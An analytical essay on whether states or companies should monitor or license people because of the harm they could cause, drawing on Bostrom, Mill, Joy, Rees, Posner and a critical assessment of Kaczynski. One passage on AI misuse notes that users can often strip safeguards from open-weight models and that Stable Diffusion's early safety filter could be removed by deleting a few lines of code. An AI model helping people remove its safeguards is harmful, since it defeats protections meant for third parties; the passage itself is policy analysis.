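# Monitoring and licensing individuals because of the harm they could cause

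## What is the argument, and what does it ask for?

Monitoring and licensing people because of the harm they could cause is a preventive form of regulation. A state or company watches what people do, or withholds a tool until they meet certain conditions, because they are able to do serious harm, whether or not there is evidence that they intend to. This is a capability-based justification. Some familiar rules already rest on one. Airline pilots need a licence however good their character, and in most countries so do buyers of blasting explosives. The argument for going further is that if biology, computing and artificial intelligence (AI) give ordinary people the power to kill thousands or millions, society can no longer wait for someone to misuse it before acting.

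### Why punishment might not be enough

Most law waits before it steps in. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), the economist Steven Shavell distinguishes three stages at which a state can intervene. It can prevent the act, for example by fencing in a reservoir that someone might pollute. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when a court convicts a man who shot at someone and missed. Or it can wait until harm has occurred and make the culprit pay.

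The state has good reasons to wait until harm occurs before it acts. Harm is evidence about which acts were dangerous, which the state often lacks beforehand, and courts have to deal only with the small share of risky behaviour that ends badly. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all the behaviour that could cause an ordinary accident. Some effective prevention would also be far too expensive, such as putting a police officer in every car to reduce bad driving.

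But the threat of a penalty deters less when the culprit is hard to catch, or when the harm is far larger than anything he could pay. In Shavell's example, an act is worth 50 to the person doing it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. Yet a penalty imposed only if harm occurs will deter him only if he has at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels a gain of 50. This is roughly why states regulate nuclear power stations in advance instead of waiting to sue the operator after a meltdown. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), names the same two weaknesses and adds that the choice between liability and regulation also depends on administrative costs and on whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk.

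Punishment works poorly against mass murder because no penalty comes near the harm, and a killer who expects to die in the attack doesn't expect to face a court. Even if a penalty deterred nearly everyone, society could rely on it only if it could absorb the occasional crime that still happened. In *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) gives the example of baseball bats, which a society can leave legal only if it can tolerate an occasional riot.

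### The five steps

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Technology raises the amount of harm that one person or a small group can do. (Empirical)
2. Among the people able to do such harm, a few will want to. (Empirical)
3. The threat of punishment does not stop those few. (Empirical)
4. Nobody can reliably pick them out in advance. (Empirical)
5. Governments or companies must therefore watch or license everyone who is able to do the harm. (Moral)

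Step 1 is partly a forecast. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the possibility that AI could let non-experts create existing weapons. How much that matters depends on what else an attack requires. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few people with many. They model an attack as a series of stages that the attacker must complete. In their model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of stages falls. The effect of a new technology therefore depends on how many hard stages it removes. If it makes one stage easy but leaves several others as hard as before, step 1 may be true of states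 and well-funded groups but false of an individual with few resources.

The best-known argument for steps 2 and 3 is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that for any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among the motives. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer severely for it, and he thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. He argues that deterrence would not be enough to stop this group even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

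Some people with the motives that make step 2 easy to believe could be deterred, so step 3 doesn't apply to them. An extortionist wants to live to collect the money, and the prospect of life in prison would presumably put off many people who are merely curious. The argument needs only the people who can't be deterred, and the one-in-a-million figure is supposed to represent their number.

Step 4 turns a case for good policing into a case for watching people nobody suspects. Dangerous people are so rare that even a good screening test would mostly flag innocent people. The state therefore couldn't rely on psychologists or detectives to identify the dangerous few, watch only them, and leave everyone else alone.

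The "must" in step 5 depends on two more factual claims, that watching or licensing would actually stop the attacks and that nothing less burdensome would. It also depends on the moral premise that preventing harm on this scale justifies burdening people who have done nothing wrong. In Bostrom's version, even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. Most people probably would. But this applies only if the surveillance is truly necessary, so someone can accept the whole conditional and still reject every monitoring scheme that anyone has proposed. Bostrom hypothesizes that, at some level of technology, civilization almost certainly faces devastation without far stronger policing and global governance, but he treats this as an open question. He also says that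 an overall verdict would have to weigh downsides that he barely discusses.

### Capability and intent

Ordinary policing starts with evidence about a particular person, such as a threat, a tip-off or a suspicious purchase. A capability-based rule applies to a virologist because of her profession, whether or not anyone suspects her. Capability is also easier to check than intent, since outsiders can often see it in a degree, a job or an order for equipment. A dangerous virologist differs from her colleagues in her intent, which stays hidden until she acts on it or talks about it.

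Shavell warns against regulating on capability alone. He argues that when the state knows only the general kind of act a person might commit, preventing all acts of that kind looks unattractive. For example, a state that cannot tell whether a man carrying a gun will threaten anyone with it may do best to permit carrying and punish brandishing. That advice assumes that the danger becomes visible before the weapon is used, while someone can still intervene. A defender of step 5 has to argue that with some technologies the danger becomes visible too late or not at all. Bostrom's own questions about feasibility are the right test of any such claim: how long does the preparation take, how visible is it, and could an observer distinguish it from behaviour that society wants to allow?

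In practice, companies often act first on capability and then on evidence of intent. A company that scans every customer's messages is acting on capability, since it has no evidence against most of them. When it closes the account of a customer who asked for help poisoning a water supply, it is acting on evidence of intent. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, 2023) describes a similar mixture for AI developers. A developer could run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and sometimes why he is buying, and compare the names with lists of known scammers or potential terrorists. Everyone would have to show identification, but only people on the lists would lose access. One objection to the identity checks is that they treat everyone as a suspect, while a separate objection to the lists is that they may be wrong.

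### Four different measures

People on both sides of the debate tend to talk as if "surveillance" or "control" were one policy. At least four are in play:

- Watching everyone. The state collects and reviews what the whole population does, whatever tools they use.
- Watching the users of one tool. Anyone may use it, but the provider or a regulator reviews what they do with it.
- Licensing a tool. Only people who have met set conditions may use it. Nobody necessarily watches them afterwards.
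- Banning a tool. Private people may not have it at all, whatever their qualifications.

Steps 1 to 4 can all be true and still support only one of these measures. Which one depends largely on whether the harm requires something scarce. Bostrom's case for worldwide real-time surveillance concerns inventions that anyone could use for mass killing with materials found everywhere, such as an imaginary nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Licensing could not prevent this, because there would be nothing distinctive to license. For present-day biology he suggests much narrower measures: background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories, licences to discourage do-it-yourself biohacking, and DNA synthesis that customers buy as a service from a few closely monitored firms instead of owning a machine. That last proposal combines a ban on the machine with monitoring of the service,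 and does not affect people who never order DNA.

Monitoring users makes sense when the way they use a tool reveals their intentions, as questions to a chatbot may. If harmful use looks the same as legitimate use until just before the harm occurs, monitoring helps little and a licence might do more. A ban is easiest to defend for something with few legitimate uses.

Anderljung and Hazell distinguish between limits on which AI models exist, who may use them, and what they may use them for. They warn that all such limits can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Monitoring everyone is almost by definition not targeted, so it fails the last condition.

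These targeted options are not always available, however, because a company can watch or license a model's users only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell report that removing the safety filter from early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting a few lines of code. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes a more extreme scenario, in which small models, or large ones spread over many machines, have dangerous abilities that are easy to bring out. Monitoring would then extend from the users of one tool to everyone, because regulators would have to cover almost every device with the computing power of a smartphone, a task the paper calls impossible.

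### A worked example

How strong a measure the argument supports is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let N be the number of people able to carry out some attack, w the share of them who try in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then:

Expected attacks a year = N × w × s

Here w is a base rate, the share of a population with the relevant trait. It already accounts for deterrence because it includes only people who act despite it. The inputs below are invented, and later sections cover the real ones.

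Suppose a million people have the technology to attempt an attack, one in a million of them tries in any year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. If the technology spreads to a billion people and nothing else changes, a thousand people try each year and a hundred succeed. The thousandfold increase comes entirely from the number of people able to attempt an attack.

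Suppose society could tolerate 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If the authorities stop a share q of attempts, N × w × s × (1 − q) attacks succeed each year, so q must be at least 1 − 0.01/(N × w × s). In the first case q is 90%, which is demanding but imaginable. In the second it is 99.99%, which means that out of a thousand attempts a year, the authorities could miss only one every ten years. Even that assumes nine out of ten missed attempts fail on their own.

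Besides interception, licensing can reduce the expected number of attacks by lowering N, and defences that make attempts fail can reduce it by lowering s. If a licence cut the number of people with the tool from a billion to 100,000, the expected number of attacks would fall to 0.01 a year without any monitoring, provided that licence holders are no more likely to attack than other people and that nobody else can get hold of the tool. A looser licence with ten million holders would leave one expected attack a year, and monitoring those holders would have to stop 99% of attacks to reach the same 0.01.

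The formula gives the expected number of attacks but ignores their size. A large country can survive a hundred murders a year but might not survive the destruction of a hundred cities. Bostrom therefore counts a technology as a threat to civilization if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Halving w halves the expected number of attacks, but Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon would be, and if three attacks would be enough to cause devastation, reducing the number from a hundred to fifty would help little.

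Real risk models use much the same calculation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) estimates the chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five starts an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a year and the share of attempts that would get past the police and start an epidemic. He does this separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. In the invented example, w stayed the same as N grew. But when Righetti models an AI system that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, he raises the number who are able and also, for the two less expert groups, the share of them who would try.

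## Who argued this before AI?

The idea that ordinary people are dangerous because of what they are able to do goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when writers had murder in mind. By 2000 the feared harm was an epidemic, and the proposed remedies had moved from punishing culprits to restricting research and making companies police their customers.

### Everyone can kill

Thomas Hobbes begins his case for government in *Leviathan* (1651) with everyone's ability to kill. In chapter 13, he argues that people differ in strength and intelligence, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others.

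Hobbes argues that general conflict begins when two people want the same thing and become enemies. Each knows that the other might attack, so the sensible course is to strike first and subdue anyone who could become a threat. A minority who enjoy conquest for its own sake are enough to start this, because they force even people who would be happy with little to build up their power. Hobbes also defends suspicion without evidence. A man who locks his doors at night, and his chests even inside his own house, is guarding against neighbours, children and servants who may have done nothing to him, and Hobbes does not think this condemns human nature.

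Hobbes's remedy in *Leviathan* is "a common power to keep them all in awe". In chapter 14, each person gives up the right to do whatever he thinks will protect him, on condition that everyone else does the same. A sovereign then enforces the agreement.

Hobbes does not conclude that the sovereign must watch everyone. The only spies in chapter 13 are the ones that kings send into neighbouring kingdoms. His sovereign keeps the peace through fear, and he lists the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. So his solution works only if step 3 of the modern argument is false, at least for nearly everyone. Fear does not deter a killer who is willing to die, but Hobbes could accept that because a murderer with a knife does not bring down the state.

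But Hobbes offers little protection against surveillance. Later in the book he lets the sovereign decide which doctrines people may teach, and the main right he thinks people cannot surrender is the right to resist attempts to kill, wound or imprison them. If punishment stopped working, a follower of Hobbes would have few grounds to object to a sovereign who watched his subjects instead.

### Poison and the register

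In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a narrower capability, the ability to buy poison. He accepts that governments may take precautions against crime as well as punish it. But he thinks they are far more likely to abuse prevention than punishment, because almost any freedom can accurately be described as making some crime easier. Access to a car, a kitchen knife or a chemistry textbook, for example, makes some crimes easier. Any capability-based justification therefore needs some limit, because otherwise it would apply to everything.

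Mill looks for the limit by going through possible rules for poison. A ban would be right if people used poison only for murder, but they also use it for useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. He accepts a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He rejects requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

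He does accept a register. The law could require the seller to write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what he bought and how much, and to ask what the poison was for and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to witness the sale.

Mill borrows the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence". Mill's first major work was editing Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, according to the introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXXI*. He models the poison register on contracts. The law requires signatures and witnesses when people make an agreement so that a court can tell what they agreed if they later quarrel, but nobody has to approve the agreement first. The register likewise creates evidence before any crime, and Mill does not ask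 the seller to judge whether the buyer's reason is good.

Whether a rule is a precaution or a prohibition therefore depends on how it affects the honest buyer. A register lets him buy poison at roughly the same price and trouble, while making a murderer much easier to catch. If a certificate is compulsory, somebody else decides whether he can buy it at all. Mill similarly argues that a tax meant to make alcohol harder to get is a prohibition for anyone who can't afford the new price. He also objects that cutting the number of pubs inconveniences everyone because some people drink too much.

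But Mill accepts some licensing. He would let only people known or vouched for as respectable sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would withdraw the licence after repeated trouble. He would also make it an offence for a man already convicted of violence while drunk to get drunk again. So he would license some sellers and keep records of some buyers, but would restrict an individual drinker only on evidence of what that person has done.

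The register's weakness is that it helps mainly after somebody is dead. That may be enough to deter an heir, who must get away with the killing to inherit. But like punishment, the register is weak against someone who doesn't care about being caught. Officials could read it as entries are added and stop suspicious sales, as some modern purchase checks allow, but they would then be deciding who may buy, which is the power Mill wanted to avoid.

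### Giving up dangerous research

In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about weapons that could not be controlled by restricting sales. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would require none of these. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", because knowing how to use these technologies would be enough to cause it.

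Self-replication made this worse. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism can copy itself, so the damage no longer depends on how much the attacker can build. Joy illustrates this with Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless killing and releases an epidemic in revenge. Joy also quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people, and remarks that the world was lucky he had not studied molecular biology.

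Joy considered defences and gave up on them. One proposal was an artificial immune system to protect the planet from runaway molecular machines, but he thought it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, by which he meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy.

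He wanted to control scientists and companies. He asked scientists to adopt a code of conduct and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it, but he acknowledged that a code would not be enough. Since the same work can serve medicine or mass murder, somebody would have to inspect laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Relinquishment therefore still involves surveillance. The advantage is that only a fairly small number of researchers need to be watched, but this advantage disappears if people can do the dangerous work without researchers.

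The precedent is also weaker than Joy suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

James Woudhuysen (2000), in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, criticised Joy's essay for underestimating the labour and money needed to turn a scientific idea into a working product, and for treating whatever was possible as inevitable. He pointed out that even for ordinary chip factories, the latest round of construction was costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He also recalled that fears after the Cold War of Russian physicists selling nuclear bombs in suitcases had come to nothing.

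Woudhuysen has so far been closer to right than Joy about nanotechnology. Joy thought machines that could assemble almost anything out of molecules were quite likely within 20 years, and they have not appeared. Woudhuysen's doubts about whether computers could ever be intelligent have held up less well. His point about cost is also weaker for genetics, because a virus that spreads from person to person doesn't need a factory. But someone still has to make the first virus, and that takes more than knowledge gained from reading.

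### A bet on a million casualties

The British astronomer Martin Rees shared Joy's fear of biology. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilization no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100, and he considered universal surveillance as one possible safeguard. He had also predicted on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future, that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020.

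The science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees's reasoning. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about terrorist groups and also about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. He thought regulation would not stop them, because states would enforce it about as well as they enforce drug laws. Bob Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* reproduces Rees's definitions, in which "bioerror" includes an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths.

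The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, sets out their disagreement. Pinker thought that such an extreme event was unlikely because nothing of the kind had happened before. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Real plots also tend to fail through incompetence, accidents, betrayal or surveillance. Rees replied that the average hardly matters when a single success could spread around the world.

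COVID-19 was easily large enough to count, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin. Pinker could have claimed victory, but both men agreed to wait for better evidence.

According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that they took the criterion from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question resolved "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

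But the bet mostly tested whether health agencies would take a position. Ridley, who believes the laboratory theory, predicted that they would stay silent whatever the truth was. Pinker told Ridley that he would put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and wrote before the deadline that winning would not answer the scientific question. A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA favored a laboratory origin, as Fortune (2025) reported, though with low confidence and without new evidence, and said that both explanations remained plausible. An intelligence agency's judgment would not have counted even before the deadline.

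Even if investigators proved a laboratory leak, we would learn little about lone attackers. A leak would mean that trained staff at an established institute had made a mistake. That is a reason to inspect laboratories, and Rees and Pinker agree that there is a case for more inspection. Rees could win his bet through either error or terror, and only terror involves anybody wanting to do harm.

The absence of a huge bioterror attack doesn't refute him either. If the chance of one had been 2% a year, the chance of seeing none in the 18 years from 2003 to 2020 would have been 0.98^18, or about 70%. At 10% a year, it would have been only 15%. So the record is evidence that such attacks weren't already likely in any given year, but it isn't enough to tell an annual risk of 2% from one of nearly zero. It is also weak evidence about the years after 2020 if the number of capable people keeps growing.

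### Putting a price on liberty

The American judge Richard Posner tried to use cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) to answer questions like how much liberty people should give up to reduce a risk that may be either 2% or close to nothing. Bioterrorism is one of the main dangers he discusses, along with asteroids, particle accelerator accidents and global warming.

Posner argues that a society should restrict civil liberties until the harm from restricting them further would outweigh the gain in safety. The right amount of restriction therefore changes as weapons become more dangerous. He complains that civil libertarians ignore this change and that most lawyers know too little science to notice it. One measure he discusses is barring students from certain countries from scientific training that could help them make weapons. Such a rule limits what people are able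 to do, using nationality as a crude guide to intent.

As an invented example, suppose an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a surveillance programme would halve that chance. The programme would save an average of 500 lives a year, and many people would accept some monitoring for that. If the chance were instead 1 in a million, the same programme would save an average of half a life a year. The benefit is a thousand times smaller because the chance of an attack is, and nobody knows how to measure that chance.

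Posner avoids this problem by running the calculation backwards. He divides what a society spends to remove a danger by the loss the danger would cause, which gives the probability at which the spending would just break even. If a government will pay no more than $10 million a year to eliminate the risk of a $100 trillion disaster, it is behaving as if the yearly risk were no greater than 1 in 10 million. This method is useful for showing that a budget makes no sense, but less useful for surveillance, where the main drawback is a loss of privacy that has no market price.

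American courts had already used similar reasoning about free speech. In 1950 Judge Learned Hand upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction. The Supreme Court adopted his test the following year but later moved to a much stricter one, under which the state can punish advocacy of violence only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The problem with Hand's test is that a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the outcome is. Posner can fairly reply that some outcomes are that terrible, and that someone still has to decide whether to impose a restriction even if they refuse to weigh the harm by its probability.

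### When anyone can threaten anyone

Benjamin Wittes, a writer on law and security, and the law professor Gabriella Blum think the picture of a balance is misleading. Their book *The Future of Violence* (2015) covers hacking, drones and engineered germs. They argue that cheap technology lets individuals attack strangers from far away, as only states once could, so that anyone can now threaten anyone else. They return to Hobbes's idea that people accept the power of the state in exchange for protection. That exchange looks worse if the state can't protect them from an anonymous attacker on another continent.

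Wittes and Blum argue that liberty and security depend on each other even though they can also undermine each other, a relationship Wittes calls a "hostile symbiosis". A gain in security therefore need not mean an equal loss of liberty. Traffic police, for example, restrict drivers, but few people would feel freer on a road without rules. If the internet became so dangerous that people were afraid to use it, some policing might likewise leave them with more freedom overall.

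Much of that policing would fall to private companies, because they own the networks and sell the software that attackers use. Wittes and Blum want companies to secure their products and help prevent abuse of their services, and legal liability is one way to make them do it. States would control the most dangerous materials, cooperate across borders and stop attacks that start on their own territory. When a government can't or won't stop such attacks, other states may have a case for acting on its territory.

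The argument about symbiosis is right, but it doesn't establish how much surveillance to have. A road with some police may be freer than both a road with none and a road with a checkpoint every mile. Anyone who proposes a new measure has to show that it would increase freedom on balance, which requires the kind of estimate Posner was trying to make.

Hackers who blackmail strangers are good evidence that anyone can threaten anyone, but almost no evidence that anyone can kill a million people. A society can deal with blackmail much as it deals with other crimes, by catching some of the culprits afterwards and accepting that it will miss others. Most of what Wittes and Blum ask of companies, such as more secure software, would be worth having even if blackmail were the only threat. Watching customers who have given no cause for suspicion is harder to justify by the threat of blackmail, and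 the case for it depends much more on the claim that anyone can kill a million people.

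## What did Kaczynski conclude from the same premise?

Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whom Joy quoted, resigned from a post at Berkeley and later lived alone in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and wounded 23. He predicted that technology would bring more and more monitoring and licensing, and he thought both were among the reasons to get rid of the technology.

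### From stronger devices to more rules

Kaczynski set out his argument in *Progress versus Liberty* (1971), seven years before his first bomb. He wrote that many new devices are "more powerful and therefore more potentially destructive" than the ones they replace, and gave the car, which replaced the horse, as an example. He added that an industrial society has more parts that must work together. He argued that rules multiply for both reasons, and he thought they served a purpose because leaving technology unregulated would end in disaster.

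Kaczynski did not think the rules came from people who hated freedom. In his account, police officials introduce new surveillance devices because they enjoy doing a job well and win the approval of other officials. He also thought each new measure removes something that few people would defend. As people get used to it, their idea of a reasonable amount of control changes, and a little more seems acceptable if it stops whatever now shocks them most.

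He illustrated this with a forecast about psychiatry. Doctors would at first use drugs and electrodes only on severely disturbed children. Once those cases had disappeared, moderately disturbed children would be the most abnormal ones left, and people would come to regard their condition with the same horror. Monitoring could spread in a similar way. For example, a company that reviewed its customers' messages for murder plots might move on to lesser crimes once murder plots had become rare.

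Kaczynski considered a new bill of rights as a defence and rejected it. He argued that a few simple principles would be either too weak to protect anyone or too strong for a modern society to work under. A detailed text would need so many exceptions that legislators would have to be able to amend it easily, and they would then do so whenever it inconvenienced them. Courts could also reinterpret it. He pointed to the constitutional right to bear arms, which he thought could not survive indefinitely against powerful social forces.

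In 1971, Kaczynski proposed stopping scientific progress by cutting off its funding. Congress would first end federal funding for research, then restrict research spending by universities that took public money, and finally forbid large corporations from supporting research. He admitted that this was unlikely. But he expected such laws, unlike a bill of rights, to last, because few young people would go into science without funding, and the demand for progress would fade after about thirty years.

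By 1995 Kaczynski wanted a revolution. In his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which he got published that year by threatening more killings, he argues that technology threatens freedom in too many places at once for anyone to defend them all. Reformers would have to win a long struggle over each one. He also thought a revolution would attract more committed followers than reform, because it promised them a new world rather than just the prevention of something bad.

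### Cars, genes and guns

Paragraph 127 of the manifesto uses the car as an example. A man on foot could once go where he pleased without observing any traffic laws. The first cars did not reduce his freedom, because nobody had to buy one. Once cars were common, drivers needed licences, tests, registration and insurance, and people on foot had to wait at traffic lights. Cities then changed until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work, so the car became close to a necessity, and people needed the state's permission to drive one.

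In paragraph 123, Kaczynski warns readers who already find the government intrusive that it will inevitably regulate their children's genes, because the consequences of unregulated genetic engineering would be disastrous. He expects governments to act on this capability-based justification, but he hates the result. He has no faith in a code of medical ethics either, since whoever writes it would be imposing their own values on everyone else's children. He argues that only a ban on all genetic engineering of human beings would protect freedom, and that no technological society would ever adopt one.

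Kaczynski came closest to Joy and Rees's argument in a letter to the philosopher David Skrbina dated 12 October 2004, published in *Technological Slavery* (2010), a collection of Kaczynski's writings. He writes that early humans often couldn't foresee the results of their actions, but the harm was limited because their powers were. With more powerful technology, he argues, even well-meant uses can have serious consequences, to say nothing of malicious ones. He refers Skrbina to Joy's essay and to Rees's *Our Final Century*. In the same letter he lists things people can no longer do freely, such as buying a firearm without a background check or starting a business without a licence. In 1971 he had explained the growth of rules by the increasing power of devices, but he doesn't give that reason for these requirements in the letter.

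Joy and Rees feared that one person might start an epidemic, a possibility Kaczynski never states explicitly in his letters to Skrbina from September 2004 to January 2005. He imagines al-Qaeda having a nuclear bomb in Washington, and a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing a third of the people in the industrialized world. He expected the public to respond to such an epidemic by demanding much stricter supervision of biotechnology. He regarded this response as an obstacle to revolution because people would blame one careless laboratory, and he wanted them to blame technology as a whole.

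### His main complaint

Kaczynski was mainly worried about the power of large organisations. In 1971 he objected that ordinary people could not own jet planes, computers or television stations, which corporations and governments would use for their own purposes. In the October 2004 letter he complained that people had more freedom than ever to have fun but no say in whether there would be a war or a nuclear accident. In a March 2005 letter he listed surveillance technology among the world's problems because it made individuals still more subject to large organisations.

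Kaczynski mostly expected technology to concentrate power, whereas the case for monitoring individuals depends on dangerous technology spreading to people who could not have had it before. He predicted in 1971 that superhuman computers would belong wholly to an elite and that the average person would have no access to them. He was wrong about access, since anyone with a phone can now use a powerful AI system, but he had a point about control, because the system usually runs on a company's computers. Licensing a tool may also increase the power he complained about if large organisations can meet the conditions more easily than individuals can.

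In 1971 he also rejected step 3, the claim that punishment no longer works. The psychologist Perry London had suggested making people abhor violence, by psychological means if necessary. Kaczynski replied that the threat of prison seemed to limit violence adequately, and that careless drivers killed far more people than violent criminals did. The threat of prison did not prevent his own bombings, but they did not threaten civilization, so they don't show that a society must prevent every attack in advance. He agrees with later defenders of monitoring mostly on step 1.

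### Did drivers lose freedom or exchange it?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly accepts much of Kaczynski's argument in *The Unabomber Was Right*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He agrees that technologies reinforce one another and that optional tools can become hard to refuse. But he denies that people end up less free, because he thinks new technology opens more choices than it closes. His evidence is the billions of people who have left villages for cities, knowing what they were giving up. He thinks Kaczynski was wrong to prefer great latitude within a few choices to modest latitude within many.

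Kelly is right about most drivers. A driving licence restricts something nobody could do before there were cars, and a person who passes the test gets a great deal of mobility in exchange for some trouble and expense. But someone whose epilepsy prevents him from driving doesn't get that mobility, and he may be less free than before if the shops have moved out of walking distance.

Kelly also treats our continued adoption of technology as proof that people have weighed the losses and found the gains larger, but it doesn't prove this. In the March 2005 letter, Kaczynski describes people he knows who think everyone would be better off without modern technology but who drive cars anyway. If one of them gave up his car, he would suffer a lot of inconvenience and nothing else would change. So his driving is poor evidence that he prefers a world full of cars. Migration is better evidence, because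 a villager who moves to the city is choosing between two existing ways of life, though his village may be getting worse because others have already left.

Kaczynski could reply that Kelly counts the wrong freedoms. He cared about control over serious matters such as food and safety, and little about a choice of films or holidays. But Kaczynski (2001), in *Letter to J.N.*, does not claim that every primitive people lived a less regimented life than ours, and cites the ritual obligations of the Ainu of Japan. He later told Skrbina that anxiety about performing these rituals correctly often led to serious psychological disorders.

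He also conceded that the value of freedom depends on what else a person lacks. In January 2005 he wrote that if he had grown up with plenty of freedom and too few physical necessities, he might have given up some of the freedom to get them. Many of the people who move to Kelly's cities are presumably making that exchange.

### Do controls only ever tighten?

Kaczynski claims that controls only tighten, since people get used to each one and a society can't give up a technology it has come to depend on. He argues in the manifesto that no law can offer permanent protection, because laws eventually change while the technology remains available.

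Kaczynski expected the right to bear arms, his own test case, to give way, but so far it has not. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that it protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home, and in 2022 the court struck down New York's rule that people must show a special need before carrying one in public. More than half of the states now let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit. Controls have tightened in one respect, because federal background checks on people who buy from licensed dealers began only in the 1990s.

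Governments have relaxed other controls. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, after more than 12 years of use. The United States long treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but dropped most of the restrictions in 2000, even though encryption had become more powerful and easier to get.

Kaczynski had an answer to cases like encryption. In the March 2005 letter he says that reform is generally possible only where people's interests coincide with the system's, and online commerce needed encryption. But this answer makes his claim very hard to test, because whenever a control disappears, he can say the system didn't need it. It also fits guns badly, since he himself had said that the right to bear arms ran counter to basic social trends.

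To show that legal protections don't last, Kaczynski also points out in the manifesto that the barriers against environmental damage had begun to crumble. But environmental laws are controls on technology, so his example shows controls loosening. He needs the narrower claim that rules restricting individuals tighten while rules restricting industry don't last. That may describe some periods well, but governments relaxed or abolished gun permits and identity cards, which restricted individuals.

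He is more persuasive about people getting used to controls. In the March 2005 letter he recalls that before the Industrial Revolution people in England and America deliberately kept their police forces weak, because they saw the police as a threat to freedom. Hardly any respectable middle-class person now thinks so. People may have forgotten what they had lost, or the police may have turned out to be more useful and less oppressive than people had feared. We can't tell which explanation is right from the change in opinion alone, but the first is plausible enough to worry about. Even reversible controls may outlast the danger that led to them if nobody regularly has to justify keeping them.

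### Would getting rid of technology help?

Even if controls could only tighten, Kaczynski's remedy wouldn't follow. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) objects that Kaczynski counts only the harms of technology. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks to advances such as vaccines, sewers and artificial fertilizer. Kaczynski admits that people without modern technology were powerless against disease, but he says they could accept it stoically. Moen asks why people today couldn't be equally stoical about the problems of industrial society. Without this double standard, Kaczynski would have to weigh the freedom people lose against the lives technology saves.

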